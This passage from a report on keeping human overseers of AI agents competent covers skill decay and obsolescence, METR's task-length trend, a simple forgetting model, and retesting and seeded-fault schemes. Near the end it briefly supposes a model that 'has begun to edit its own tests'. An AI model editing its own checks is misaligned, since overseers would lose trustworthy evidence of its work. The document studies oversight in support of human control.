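Training specialists often cite a much faster rate. In the IBM report *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues put the half-life of a learned skill, the time in which it loses half its value, at an estimated five years, and less for technical skills. They say the estimate was once 10 to 15 years. They attribute these figures to another source and give no supporting measurements. SHRM's *Employers Need to Broaden Strategies to Close Skills Gap* (2019) left out the word "estimated" when it reported the older figure.

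The idea is much older than AI. A Time magazine article, apparently from 1963, reported an estimate that new engineering graduates had a professional half-life of about ten years, so half of what they knew would be obsolete in 1973.

*Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, an opinion article on the recruitment site ERE, traces the idea to a May 1969 paper by a Philadelphia professor who had measured how quickly course names changed in five engineering programmes. The paper appears to be Zelikoff's "On the Obsolescence and Retraining of Engineering Personnel". In ATD's *Letters to the Editor* (1969), from a training journal, a reader praised it for quantifying the problem. The paper can't be the origin of the idea if the magazine article appeared six years earlier, but it may be the oldest attempt to measure obsolescence.

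Course names are a weak measure of skill, because a university can rename a course without changing what it teaches, or replace the whole syllabus and keep the name. Names from five engineering programmes are also not evidence about the skills of nurses or of people who supervise AI agents. The five-year figure does not appear to be based on measurements of what people can do, so a certification body should not use it to set a renewal date.

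ERE argues that employers should invest more in durable skills, citing an analysis of 80 million job postings in which seven of the ten most requested skills were durable ones. Employers often request skills such as communication because these are general, so the list is weak evidence about technical work. But the distinction between durable and short-lived skills is useful for overseers. Comparing an agent's action with the original request will probably remain useful for years, while knowing where a particular product keeps its permission settings may not.

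### Skills that people hand over to AI

Skill decay usually affects people who have been away from a task, but operators can lose skills while working every day, because supervising an agent gives them practice in approving and reviewing work but not in doing the work the agent has taken over. The World Economic Forum article on oversight gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may no longer be able to notice a strategic omission. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which better automation leaves operators less prepared to intervene.

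The concern is plausible, and research on skill retention partly supports it, since unused skills decline. But this is not direct evidence that AI causes the decline. In the coding experiment mentioned earlier, people who used an agent finished their first task with a weaker understanding of the code. They may never have acquired that understanding, which is a different problem from losing it.

To measure loss through reliance, the retailer could test its engineers on repairing a database without the agent, before they started using it and again a year later. It would also need to test similar engineers who had not used the agent. If average scores fell by ten points among the users and two among the others, reliance on the agent would be a likely cause of the eight-point difference.

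Some engineers might still repair the database well when working alone, yet accept the agent's faulty repairs without checking them. More practice at repairs might not help these engineers, because they would still have the skill but not be using it. A second test, in which the agent proposes a faulty repair, would identify them.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that people who have lost the skill itself practice regularly without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The right amount of practice presumably depends on the task. An engineer who may have to restore the database alone at night needs to rehearse that job, but perhaps not every kind of programming the agent now does.

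### Ten doublings in a three-year certificate

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If the trend continued, that length would double about ten times during a three-year certificate, making the tasks about a thousand times longer at renewal than at the operator's exam.

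An operator's skill becomes obsolete when the operator's work changes. METR's estimate describes what the models can do, so it does not imply that an operator's skills lose half their value every 3.6 months. An agent that can work alone for a day instead of an hour still needs limits on which tables it can delete, and its operator still needs to know whether the logs are complete and how to restore a backup.

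Some skills may become more valuable as agents work for longer before anyone looks at the result, such as setting the right permissions and choosing which parts of the result to check. Other skills can become obsolete without any advance in the models. For example, Anthropic made automated checks the default in its coding agent, a change that left users with fewer commands to approve and did not require a new model.

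To convert METR's estimate into a rate of obsolescence, a certification body would need to know how much of an operator's skill becomes outdated with each doubling. At 5 per cent per doubling, about 60 per cent of the original skill would still be useful after ten doublings (0.95¹⁰); at 20 per cent, about 11 per cent would be. Nobody appears to have measured this share, but the body could estimate it by having experts review an old exam every six months and mark the questions whose answers had changed.

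### How forgetting and obsolescence combine

A simple model shows how much the renewal date depends on these rates. In the model, an operator who doesn't practise has forgotten half of what a course taught after 12 months, and half of the material is obsolete after 24 months. The 12-month figure is close to the 11 months that Tatel and Ackerman found for mixed measures of performance, but the 24-month figure is only a guess.

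What remains useful after *t* months is the material that the operator still remembers and that still applies. If the two processes are independent, its share is

0.5^(*t*/12) × 0.5^(*t*/24) = 0.5^(*t*/8)

because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Together, the two processes halve the value of the course in eight months. The useful share falls to 80 per cent after 8 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 2.6 months.

| Months since training | Still remembered | Still applicable | Both |
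|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 86% | 93% | 80% |
| 8 | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| 12 | 50% | 71% | 35% |
| 36 | 12.5% | 35% | 4% |

These percentages refer to the improvement from the course, not the operator's whole ability. For example, an engineer who caught 40 per cent of seeded faults before a course and 80 per cent just after it would keep 35 per cent of that 40-point gain a year later, and so would catch about 54 per cent. If the employer required at least 70 per cent, the engineer would fall below the standard after about 3.3 months. Someone who had barely passed would fall below it almost at once, so how long people continue to meet the standard depends on how far above the pass mark they scored as well as how quickly they forget.

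The renewal date depends heavily on how fast operators forget. An operator who practises enough to forget nothing loses only what becomes obsolete, and keeps 80 per cent of the course's value for 7.7 months instead of 2.6. If operators forget half of the training in four months, as in the German phishing study, the useful share falls to 80 per cent in just over a month.

The model also treats obsolescence as gradual, although it tends to come in jumps. An operator's knowledge may stay current for five months and then lose a quarter of its value on the day a new version arrives. Forgetting may not follow the model's halving curve either. Tatel and Ackerman estimated a roughly constant monthly loss, which would eventually use up the whole gain, whereas halving always leaves some. And if people mostly forget details that were about to become obsolete, they lose less than the model predicts.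 The model is a reason to measure these rates, but its 2.6-month figure should not be used as a renewal rule.

### When to renew

Many credentials renew on a fixed schedule, often by requiring hours of further education. ISACA, for example, requires ten hours a year of its certified AI auditors. An employer could instead retest operators whenever the agent gets a new model or new permissions, or check them continuously by planting faults in their ordinary work.

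| | Annual credits | Retest after a change | Continuous seeded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Helps only if the course includes practice | Goes unnoticed while the system stays the same | Shows up in the tasks where the employer plants faults |
| Obsolescence | Depends on how current the course is | Shows up when the change happens | Shows up only if the faults come from the current agent |
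| Reliance on AI | Usually goes unnoticed | Shows up if part of the test is done without the agent | Shows whether people still check, not whether they could do the work alone |
| Main cost | Staff time | New test material for each change | Planting faults safely and keeping them realistic |

Annual credits are the easiest to administer and provide the least evidence of competence. In the hospital study, how recently people had taken the annual course made no measurable difference to whether they clicked on a bad link. Reinheimer and colleagues argue for reconsidering standards that require a reminder only every twelve months. Credits do give busy staff protected time to learn about new systems, and they would be more useful if staff spent some of the hours restoring a test database or judging an agent's recent mistakes.

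Retesting operators after a change is the most direct response to obsolescence. If the coding agent gets access to the payment system, the engineer should show that they understand the new risks before that access begins. The test can be short because it needs to cover only what has changed. Four half-hour tests a year would take two hours of an operator's time, a fifth of the time ISACA's credits require, although somebody would have to write each test.

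The employer also needs a rule for which model changes require retesting operators. Retesting everyone after every minor update would soon make the tests a formality. One option is to give the new model a fixed set of old tasks and see whether it makes new kinds of mistakes. If an outside firm already runs technical tests on the agent every quarter, its findings could serve the same purpose. A short notice to operators might be enough when the new model behaves much like the old one, but a model that has begun to edit its own tests would justify retesting the operators.

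People forget procedures they rarely use, even when nothing has changed to trigger a retest. Operators therefore also need emergency drills at fixed intervals, as reactor operators have in their annual operating tests. A database-restoration drill every six months would be a reasonable starting point, given how quickly accuracy declined in Tatel and Ackerman's review. The employer could lengthen the interval if operators kept passing without extra preparation.

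Seeded faults measure what operators do during ordinary work, which the other methods can't, but each operator's results accumulate slowly. With three seeded faults a month, an employer might retest anyone who missed at least three of the nine in a quarter. Each quarter, that rule would flag about 54 per cent of operators whose detection rate had fallen to 70 per cent, and about 5 per cent of those who still caught 90 per cent. Over a year, it would flag about one in five of these good operators at least once. A poor quarter therefore justifies a retest, but not the withdrawal of a certificate.

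Results for a whole team are more informative. Twenty operators would face 180 planted faults a quarter, and a drop from 162 caught to 144 would probably not be due to chance. The employer would still have to find out whether the operators had forgotten something, the agent had changed or the workload had grown. It would also have to replace old faults regularly, because operators could become good at spotting last year's mistakes while missing those of the current model.

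If an outside body certifies general skills and the employer approves people for a particular agent, as suggested earlier, the certificate and the approval can expire at different times. The certificate could last two or three years and show the exam date and the type of agent. The approval would lapse when the agent changed enough to require a retest. At the retailer, the engineer might remain certified in agent oversight but lose permission to approve database changes until passing a half-hour test on the new model.

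Auditors need a test that doesn't rely on planted faults, because someone who completes three audits a year has few chances to encounter one. Each year, they could examine a new set of logs and safety claims, with some evidence missing, and explain what they could not conclude. Examiners would have to update the material as agents and the methods of testing them changed, but could keep testing whether auditors notice the missing evidence.
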